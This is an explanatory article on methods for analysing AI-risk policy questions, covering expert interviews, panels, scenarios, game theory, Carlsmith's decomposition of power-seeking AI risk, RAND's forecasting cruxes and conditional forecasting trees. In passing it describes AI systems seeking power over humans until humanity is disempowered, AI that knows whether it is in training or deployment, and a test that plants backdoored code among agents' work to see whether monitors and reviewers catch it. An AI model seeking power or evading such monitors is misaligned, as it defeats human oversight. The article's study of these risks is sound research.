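# How to analyse strategic questions about AI risk: interviews, expert panels, scenarios and games

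## Strategic questions about AI risk and the ways of studying them

A strategic question about AI risk is one whose answer should change what someone does about advanced AI, such as whether a government slows its development or which research a foundation funds. People who study such questions cannot test the outcome in advance, so they have borrowed methods from fields with the same problem. Expert panels that work in anonymous rounds come from the RAND Corporation, scenario planning from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, and game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, from economics and Cold War strategists.

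One strategic question facing American policymakers in the autumn of 2026 was whether a government should require AI companies to report how far AI automates their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urge policymakers to consider such a requirement. Companies use new systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which figures a company must report. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a disclosure framework, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Another option is a ban. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according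 to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

No experiment will settle whether a reporting rule for AI companies would make anyone safer. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so nobody can apply the rule to half of them and compare the two groups, and nobody can rerun 2027 without the rule. Experiments do help with parts of the problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the work of a company's AI agents and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This test would measure how well oversight works inside one company, but not whether a law requiring the company to report the figure would make anyone safer.

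Trend lines look more promising, because the trends are steep. In March 2026 AI systems at the company Anthropic did 1% of the research work largely on their own, with only broad human supervision; by August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share was 26%. Extrapolation has also worked before. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Forecasting AI Progress*: in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. But chess ratings directly measured what Russell and Norvig wanted to forecast, whereas the share of work that AI does is at best a proxy for the pace of research, and Pistillo and colleagues call the link between the two uncertain. They add that companies publish such figures voluntarily, sporadically and each by its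 own measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the standard tests of AI ability concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out thinking up and choosing research ideas. There is also hardly any data on consequences, such as how often errors that AI introduces escape human review.

Even if someone had a reliable curve for automation, the speed of progress would still depend on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r* in their paper on the intelligence explosion. It compares the growth of AI research labour, once AI does all the research, with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds enough research labour to speed up the next. Estimates from historical data in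 three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

The need for computing power may well also prevent such an explosion. The limited data suggest that improvements in software alone cannot produce one if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether it does. A better estimate of *r* requires companies' own figures on how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. A reporting rule would therefore produce some of the evidence that would help a government decide on it, and a government that must decide before it has that evidence has to rely on judgement.

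### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by the AI's effects, not by how it works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, though usage varies. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) instead define it as AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and they note that no definition is universally accepted. A system could pass a broad set of cognitive tests and still be unable to do most jobs, so two experts who give dates ten years apart for "AGI" may disagree only about what the term means.

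Timelines are estimates of when a stated level of AI capability will arrive. Takeoff refers to both the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it and the speed of that change. The two are distinct, though people often conflate them. Someone can consistently expect AGI to arrive late and a fast takeoff to follow, or AGI to arrive soon and improve gradually for decades. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is an acceleration driven by AI itself that compresses years of progress into months or less.

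For the reporting rule, the speed of takeoff arguably matters more than timelines. A government can wait for the first signs of automation before legislating if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast, the rule has to be in force already, with officials who know how to read the reports, because the most important developments would be over before a legislature could act.

### Three kinds of question

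A strategic question about AI risk usually contains three others: what will happen, what would follow if it did, and what an actor should do. Analysts who go straight from a forecast to a policy skip the second question and the reasoning needed to answer the third. A person may accept that AI will soon do nearly all AI research and expect little harm from it. Another may expect great harm and still oppose a particular law because they fear how officials would use it.

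People can also disagree about a forecast and still agree on a policy, which is the better reason for keeping the questions apart. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. They disagreed about timelines and about whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that ought to trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them, but almost all favoured transparency measures. A better forecast of timelines would probably not have changed these researchers' views on transparency.

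| Question | In the reporting case | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | When will AI do nearly all the research at a leading company? | Trend lines where a good measure exists; otherwise surveys and expert panels |
| What would follow if it did? | Could human reviewers still catch errors? How would rival companies react? | Interviews to collect possible mechanisms; scenarios; formal models; games where the outcome turns on how actors respond to one another |
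| What should an actor do? | Should a government require reports, impose a ban or wait? | Scenarios as tests of each option; games with people who would have to decide; panels that rate options and give reasons |

The matches between questions and methods are loose, and a good interviewer will touch on all three questions in a single interview. None of the methods in the right-hand column can determine which values should guide a choice. A panel can show that experts differ over how much secrecy a company deserves, but how much to allow remains a political decision.

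### How the field took shape

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used philosophical analysis and provided many of the concepts used in the discussion, including the distinction between slow, medium and fast takeoff. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, places it among writings that describe possible futures but give few details of the process behind them, which makes it hard for another analyst to repeat the work or find its errors.

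Researchers soon divided the work on superintelligence into three areas. Technical foresight covers what properties such machines might have, strategy covers how society can best reduce the risk of losing control of them, and system design covers how to build reliable machines or contain unreliable ones. The areas depend on each other. A strategy that relies on containment is of little use if engineers cannot build the containment, and strategists can tell engineers which kinds of containment would matter.

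By 2017 the middle area was called AI strategy research, defined broadly as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its political, economic, military, ethical and governance aspects. Many people in the field thought its questions were still too tangled for ordinary research and first had to be separated into pieces that an economist or a lawyer could work on. Until then, it seemed wiser to make only a few safe recommendations, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races, than to push for particular laws. That patience made sense when there was little to legislate about, but it is harder to defend now that rival proposals on self-improving AI are in circulation.

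In his dissertation at Arizona State University, Miles Brundage criticised analysts of AI for repeatedly starting from scratch. Energy policy had official statistics and climate policy had an international panel that compared expert views, but AI had no shared set of scenarios for checking new claims. Brundage therefore tried three methods: expert elicitation (drawing out experts' judgements by a set procedure), scenario planning and formal modelling.

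The main trial of elicitation was a workshop in February 2017, which Brundage ran with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three dozen specialists in fields from cybersecurity to counterterrorism discussed malicious uses of AI, then rated possible countermeasures by usefulness and feasibility. The ratings showed which measures nearly everyone supported and which divided the group. The group foresaw fake media in general but did not consider face-swapped videos for "revenge porn", which appeared soon afterwards. A second, much smaller trial surveyed nine people. Eight of them said the AI research community was mostly open with its results, but their answers about how open it should be in future ranged from "completely open" (two people) to "mostly closed" (four). Brundage grants that a sample of nine proves nothing about the profession, but it is plausible that experts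 agree about the present and disagree about what they want.

At a scenario-planning workshop in Oxford in June 2017, 11 participants built four futures from two dimensions: whether countries and companies compete or cooperate over AI, and whether governments treat it as a security matter. Earlier discussions had tended to treat these as one dimension, assuming that a world of military AI would be a world of rivalry. Separating them allowed for a future resembling arms control, in which governments treat AI as a security matter and countries and companies still cooperate. Participants said the day widened their thinking, but their average confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, barely changed, from 58.75 before the workshop to 58.59 after it. The group spent so long choosing the dimensions that it never turned its notes into proper narratives.

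Brundage and David Kristoffersson began the formal modelling by trying to simulate developers who share research with one another. They struggled with the seemingly simple question of how much capability each developer should have after sharing. If one has a capability of 10 and another has 20, and they share everything, 30 is too high for either, because much of their knowledge overlaps and neither can hand over its staff or hardware. Every alternative rule led to different results, capabilities often rose implausibly fast, and the pair never finished the model. Brundage still considers the attempt informative, because building the model required an answer to a question that, as far as Brundage knew, nobody had asked in years of argument about openness.

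Game theory can model two countries that can each cooperate on AI or defect, for example by neglecting safety to get ahead. Let *a* be the payoff to each when both cooperate, *b* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *c* the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and *d* the payoff to each when both defect. People who talk of an "AI arms race" tend to assume a Prisoner's Dilemma, where *b* > *a* > *d* > *c* and defecting is the better choice whatever the other side does. Brundage proposed the Stag Hunt as an alternative, where *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c* and each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The games differ in whether *a* is larger than *b*, and this affects which policies would work. If rival AI companies are in a Stag Hunt, reports showing each that the others are not cutting corners could be enough to keep them all careful. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the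 same reports would not change any company's best move, so penalties would be needed. Determining which game the companies are in requires evidence from outside the model about the payoffs and about what each company believes about the others.

Brundage concluded that the methods belong in an "integrated portfolio", in which expert judgements feed into the scenarios, scenarios are used to challenge the experts, and both help to set the numbers in a model. The original plan was to use results from the simulation in the scenario workshop, but problems with the simulation disrupted this. The exercise was a weak comparison because the three methods dealt with different topics and involved partly different people, and the person who ran them also judged them, largely on participants' remarks. It supports the claim that the methods yield different things, but it does not show which is best. Koessler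 and Schuett give similar advice. After reviewing ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they recommend that companies use several rather than rely on any one.

Such work grew quickly from about 2022. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 98% favoured risk assessments before a company deploys a model. Earlier interview studies on automated AI research had five or eight participants, while Field and colleagues interviewed 25. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a tabletop exercise, a facilitated game in which people play the actors and decide what to do. In March 2026, RAND published lessons from a scenario about a cyber surprise. Chan and colleagues now list war games of an intelligence explosion among the steps that governments should consider. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft,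 companies that a reporting rule might well apply to.

### The order of work

The input each method needs suggests an order: framing, asking, imagining, playing and checking. Framing means breaking the question into parts and finding the cruxes, the points on which a different answer would change someone's conclusion. For the reporting rule, one crux could be whether experiments need ever more computing power. Asking, through interviews, surveys and panels, comes next because experts know things that nobody has written down, and their disagreements supply the dimensions along which scenarios can vary. A written scenario contains only the reactions its author thought of, and playing it through with different people as the company, the regulator and a foreign rival brings out others.

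Before the results are in, the analyst writes down which events would count against the conclusion, and then watches for them. In the reporting case, Anthropic's 26% is an obvious figure to use. Anyone who bases advice on that trend can state now what they expect the figure to be in six months, and what they would recommend if it turned out to be 30% or 80%.

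## Breaking a strategic question into answerable parts

To break up a strategic question, an analyst first writes down the decision it bears on, including who must make it and by when. For example, the analyst might replace "Is self-improving AI dangerous?" with a decision such as "Should Congress require AI companies to report each quarter how much of their research AI does?", which leaves much less to study. The analyst then lists the claims on which the decision depends. For the reporting rule, these might be that AI will soon do most of the research at leading companies, that progress will then speed up, that officials would not learn of this in time without reports, and that they could do something useful with the reports.

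The analyst then orders the claims so that an expert can judge each one assuming the earlier ones are true. The order affects the answers. For example, officials would probably notice slow progress from the products on sale, but they could easily miss fast progress inside a company. Finally, the analyst changes each answer in turn to see whether the advice changes. If it does, that question is a crux. Voluntary publication is a crux because a rule would add little if companies were going to publish good figures anyway, however fast AI improves. Whether AI takes over most research in 2029 or 2031 probably isn't one, because Congress would have to act before either date.

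### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

One much-discussed decomposition concerns AI systems that seek power over humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

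| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
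| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The numbers are subjective, but Carlsmith gives reasons that a reader can dispute one at a time. The second premise could fail if collections of specialised tools do the work without forming a system that plans. On the third, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, but competition and profit to tempt some developers into deploying risky systems. The fourth requires that people fail to learn enough from earlier, smaller incidents. The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is large, since a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost.

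Carlsmith is unsure of the total. His low and high estimates for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but the report still gives the original six numbers, so readers cannot see which of them changed. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would be only 7.9%, so faster progress in AI cannot by itself explain the increase. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

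Carlsmith does not compare possible responses to the risk, so an analyst who wants to use his argument has to supply the decision. Suppose a foundation would fund work on this risk only if its probability were above 2%. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the third would have to fall from 40% to below 16% to change the foundation's decision. Research on how hard it is to build safe systems could plausibly lower it that far. The sixth would have to fall from 95% to below 37%, and it is hard to think of a study that would do that, so the foundation need not spend long on it. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about it very much either. Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, so when choosing between projects, the foundation should ask which premise it can lower most cheaply, which need not be the most uncertain one.

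Other analysts can divide the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the evidence under a similar list of claims, but it separates two claims that Carlsmith's third premise combines: that AI systems develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that they seek power to achieve them. It adds the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. This finer division probably suits experimenters better, because an experiment can provide evidence about one of these claims and leave the others open.

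### Correlated premises and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of enough uncertain premises always gives a small number, which may be too low. Carlsmith discusses this worry, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy", and divides it into several possible biases. One is ignoring correlation between premises. Suppose that building safe AI is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that each of two premises is 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each premise has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The right answer is 41%, because once the first premise has come true, building safe AI is probably hard, and the second premise is then 82% likely. With three such premises, the same mistake gives 12.5% instead of 36.5%.

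Carlsmith's chain avoids this error in principle, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. But a person asked for the fifth probability has to imagine that four alarming things have already happened, and may not adjust their estimate enough. People are also reluctant to call any claim 98% or 99% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He puts little weight on the agreement, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. A stronger check would be to show the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one.

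Carlsmith's main reply is that the alternatives have faults too. Someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly, or uses very few premises, may overlook how many things have to go wrong. When he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* on an internet forum, a commenter objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident. Carlsmith answered that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem, which adequately defends the method but not the 5% estimate.

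The product may also be too low, apart from any correlation, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps in the chain doesn't hold. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system lacking one of the three properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

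In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, says the two differ because Carlsmith's model requires all six conditions to hold, while Soares's requires only one of several. Three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 5%, give a total of about 14%, but if all three would occur in exactly the same circumstances, the total is still 5%. Correlation therefore lowers the probability that at least one of several routes leads to disaster, whereas it raises the probability that every premise in a chain holds. A critic who says that there are many routes needs to list them, estimate the probability of each and say how far they overlap, which is at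 least as much work as Carlsmith did.

Dividing a strategic question into parts quickly creates a lot of work. A strategist at BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, tried to divide about five major risks into scenarios, the scenarios into steps, and the steps into measures that might block them. This produced about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures. The approach suited bioterrorism fairly well, because an attacker has to get instructions, obtain materials, make a pathogen and release it, and a measure that stops any of these steps stops the attack. It suited a gradual loss of control much less, because many things go wrong together, including the institutions that should correct them, and any one failure would usually be harmless on its own. The measures also conflicted with one another and did not form a plan. The strategist made more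 progress by starting from a good outcome and naming a few milestones towards it, such as the technical ability to control advanced AI and an agreement to deploy only AI that people can control.

### RAND's three cruxes

A chain of premises suits a question about a single outcome. Where experts disagree about the whole course of AI development, it can be quicker to look for the cruxes directly. In a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace disagreement about AGI to three cruxes, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

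The capability crux is whether existing deep-learning designs will reach AGI if companies give them more computing power and data. People who think so point to scaling laws, which describe how performance has improved regularly with both over several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that the designs lack something essential, such as a grasp of cause and effect, or that developers will run short of high-quality public text, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so higher scores would not settle the disagreement. It would be more informative to see whether the new systems can handle unfamiliar kinds of task, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems. If they can, the case for scaling becomes much stronger. If they remain unreliable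 despite a huge increase in computing power, the doubters' case becomes stronger. However, designing tests that distinguish real generalisation from recombination of training data is an unsolved problem.

Diffusion concerns how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. Some people expect it to be fast because very capable systems would solve their own deployment problems. Others expect regulation, liability, public opposition and the slow construction of robots and factories to delay deployment. The evidence in the review fits both views. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but in a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI while believing that it had made them 20% faster. Weak productivity figures are little evidence for either view, since electricity also took decades to affect them. Sarma and colleagues doubt that small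 pieces of evidence will resolve the disagreement. Resolving it may require systems far more capable than today's, or a better theory of which abilities would overcome the obstacles. A policy that depends on the speed of diffusion should therefore work tolerably well whether diffusion is fast or slow.

The takeoff crux is how fast takeoff would be and whether outsiders would see it in time to respond. Those who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect an intelligence explosion inside companies. A third group thinks that limits on hardware, data or ideas will keep progress slow, so a decade or more could pass between AI that automates research and AI far beyond human ability.

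Two useful measurements are the share of AI research that AI does and the length of the tasks that AI can finish alone, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI's share of research may have to grow just to keep progress at its present pace. The rise in that share at Anthropic from 1% to 26% in five months is therefore weaker evidence of a fast takeoff than it looks, unless the company's results also start coming faster.

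Combining the answers gives four positions, which Sarma and colleagues describe as idealised types.

| Position | Answers to the cruxes | Expected arrival | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Existing designs suffice with small improvements; diffusion is fast; AI-driven research shortens takeoff | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety; prepare for rapid social change |
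| Paradigm-shift advocate, moderate | Scaling helps, but AGI needs some new designs; diffusion is uncertain; takeoff is gradual | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s | Build capacity steadily; watch key indicators |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical | Deep learning has fundamental limits; takeoff is not yet worth discussing | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI; avoid the cost of preparing too much; fund varied approaches |
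| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, even inside companies, but diffusion is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, whenever AGI arrives | Separate capability from impact; adjust labour policy as effects appear |

Sarma and colleagues define a crux by its effect on timelines, which is narrower than a decision-maker needs. A scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic could both support a reporting rule, in which case the cruxes that divide them would not affect that decision. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by recommending asking how a forecast would differ under each policy. An official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

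### Conditional trees and the value of information

Carlsmith and the RAND researchers chose the parts of their questions themselves, while the Forecasting Research Institute got them from experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a diagram in which each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and each branch shows how the probability of a final outcome would change. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

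The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that would raise it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030. The interviewee chose the best suggestion, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had happened. The interviewer and interviewee then repeated these steps for later dates, covering up to three dates in total.

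Most suggestions were too vague to judge later whether they had come true, so a separate team rewrote them. One expert had suggested the development of APS systems, as Carlsmith defines them. The team turned this into the question of whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. Another expert feared that AI would shut many people out of some important part of public life. The team's question sets thresholds for this, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The team ended up with 75 questions.

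McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which in their study means how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about the final outcome. A question scores low if it is about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

Consider someone who gives the final outcome a probability of 10%. An indicator has a 30% chance of occurring, and if it occurs this person's belief will rise to 20%. The belief if it does not occur then follows, because the two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances, must average out at the present one: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × *x* = 10%, so *x* is about 5.7%. McCaslin and colleagues measure the distance from an old belief *p* to a new belief *q* with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

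*D* = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The move from 10% to 20% comes to 0.064 bits and the move from 10% to 5.7% to 0.017 bits. Weighting them by 0.3 and 0.7 gives an expected gain of 0.031 bits. The largest possible expected gain, from learning the final outcome itself, is the entropy of the starting belief *p*, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0.469 bits for a belief of 10%. Dividing the expected gain by this maximum gives the indicator a score of about 6.7%. An indicator that would raise the belief to 50% but has only a 1% chance of occurring scores about 1.6%.

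The score measures changes in belief, which matter to a decision only if they cross the threshold for acting differently. The first indicator would move a government's estimate of the risk to either 20% or 5.7%. A government that would act on any risk above 15% therefore has good reason to watch it, but one with a 5% threshold doesn't need it for this choice, because it would act either way.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause extinction, tested the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 and then much longer on a shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues obtained ratings for 13 of the interview questions and for ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative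 as the platform questions (*p* = .025). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in 40 such tests. For questions with dates from 2050 to 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = .10).

The best question overall scored 6.34%, slightly less than the first indicator above. It was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. The best question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of public life, averaged 3.55%, but one forecaster accounted for most of that. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of their estimated extinction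 risk, and their score for the question was 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the average score for the 2030 interview questions would be about a third lower, but still well above the average for the platform questions.

The comparison also favoured the experts' questions, because quick ratings by the same eight people helped to choose the shortlist. The platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and users of forecasting platforms often pick events that interest them for their own sake. No one knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts decades ahead. Some forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted one another, and by spring 2024 two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction. The result makes it plausible that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions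 than taking popular ones, but not that the true ratio is close to nine. From 2030, when many of the questions resolve, the researchers could ask the same forecasters whether their beliefs had changed as they expected.

The method also takes a lot of work, and experts were much more willing to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues now recommend turning only one or two suggestions from each interview into full forecasting questions.

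## Planning and conducting expert interviews

After listing the cruxes, an analyst usually asks people who know more about them. Most studies of AI risk use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but can ask follow-up questions. Interviews take far more time per person than surveys and produce worse statistics, but they reveal people's reasons, views that nobody has written down, and questions the analyst had not thought of.

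Surveys had shown that AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do all their work range from years to centuries. To find out why, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. They agreed that AI would take over coding and debugging first, but not on when. The two most pessimistic also doubted that an AI able to run well-defined experiments would save them much work. A survey of dates alone would not have shown that they disagreed partly about how useful improvements in AI would be, as well as how fast they would come.

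Some of what experts know is never published. One of Owen's participants spent much of the working day dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely mention. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts because many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations.

Interviewees can also show that a question rests on a bad assumption, or raise a topic that the questions left out. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew at its usual rate. The researchers pointed out that a company with that much labour would use it to get more computing power, for example by designing better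 chips. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about automated AI research and did not ask about reporting rules, yet five of them clearly preferred transparency to fixed red lines, often without being prompted.

Three studies differed considerably at almost every step. The largest was by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who conducted 97 interviews in about a month and published most of the transcripts with an overview called *Interviews*. The other two were by McLean and by Field and colleagues.

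| | Gates | McLean | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to March 2022 | March 2023 to February 2024 | August to September 2025 |
| Participants | 97 | 17 | 25 of 182 invited |
| Who counted as an expert | 92 researchers who had submitted papers to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML; 5 recommended experts | AI safety experts | Researchers at leading AI companies; researchers with published work on self-improving AI |
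| Recruitment | Random draw from the submissions, then paid interviews | Varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, ease of contact | Literature search (7), conference workshops (8), networks and referrals (10) |
| Questions | When AGI will arrive, two arguments for risk, interest in safety research; others if time allowed | Five main questions | 14 questions in 40 to 60 minutes |
| Anonymity | Anonymised transcripts from 83 people | Many participants named | Anonymous by default |
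| Who is missing | People who ignore cold emails | Anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | The 157 who did not take part |

### Whom to count as an expert

Gates interviewed machine-learning researchers regardless of their views on the field's risks. The typical participant was about 30 years old, 38 of the 97 were PhD students, and about two-thirds worked only in universities. Gates noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that most had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They were experts on how AI systems work but not on how those systems will affect society. Their answers are good evidence of how technically competent people react when they first hear an argument about AI risk, but weak evidence about whether the argument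 is right.

McLean chose people who had thought about the subject for years, which has the opposite drawback. Everyone McLean approached already took the idea of AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The interviews help show where insiders disagree, but they cannot show whether the insiders' shared starting point would hold up to questioning by an intelligent outsider.

Nobody from MIRI was available, which mattered because MIRI had been influential in the field and several participants criticised it. McLean acknowledges having had little chance to include MIRI's side. An analyst who can't interview a group can at least present its published arguments, such as Soares's comments on Carlsmith, alongside the criticisms.

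Field and colleagues interviewed both insiders and outsiders: seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Former employees are especially useful interviewees because they have seen how the companies work and can probably speak more freely than current employees.

Owen set the most specific selection criteria. Participants needed publications at leading conferences or similar experience, and Owen looked for people who had improved the design of AI models, enhanced models after training or helped to build large ones. These criteria suited a study of AI researchers' daily work and which parts of it could be automated.

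Few people are experts on every part of a strategic question, so it is better to go through the cruxes and ask who would know about each. An engineer at an AI company may know how much of the company's code AI writes, but not what an official would do with that figure. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that checking whether developers obeyed red lines would be "a nightmare". That remark is little evidence of whether verification can work, but it is a good reason to interview someone who has verified compliance with an arms-control treaty.

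### Recruitment and sample size

Random selection does not guarantee a random sample. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the researchers drawn from the conference submissions responded. At that rate, 92 interviews would take more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the sample had favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and who liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. The invitation probably did not select for people who were already worried about AI, because it offered payment and asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety.

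Field and colleagues got a better response rate, about 14% (25 of 182), from a narrower population. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and wrote to people who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had defended or criticised the idea of an explosion. They also recruited from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. This brought in some critics, but hardly anyone who thinks the idea too implausible to write about.

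The third route included snowball sampling, asking participants for further names. It reaches people who ignore strangers, but it tends to collect friends who agree with each other. To counter this, the interviewers asked for people who had thought deeply about the subject, might see it differently or might disagree with the person recommending them. Any study can do the same at no cost. A study should also report invitations and acceptances for each route. If 60% of the people contacted through friends agree to take part, but only 5% of the authors found by searching do, the friends' views will be overrepresented in the transcripts.

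Some studies choose a one-sided sample on purpose. For *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, researchers at the group AI Impacts interviewed prominent people who were relatively optimistic that developers would make advanced AI safely. This is a sensible way to collect the best reasons for optimism, but it can't show how common that optimism is. Leibowich and colleagues found all five participants through their professional networks, and they think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade.

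The number of interviews needed depends on how rare a view the analyst wants to hear. If a fraction *f* of a population holds some objection, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one person in ten holds the objection, the chance is 41% with five interviews, 57% with eight, 83% with 17 and 93% with 25. If one person in 50 holds it, the chance is only 40% with 25 interviews and 86% with 97.

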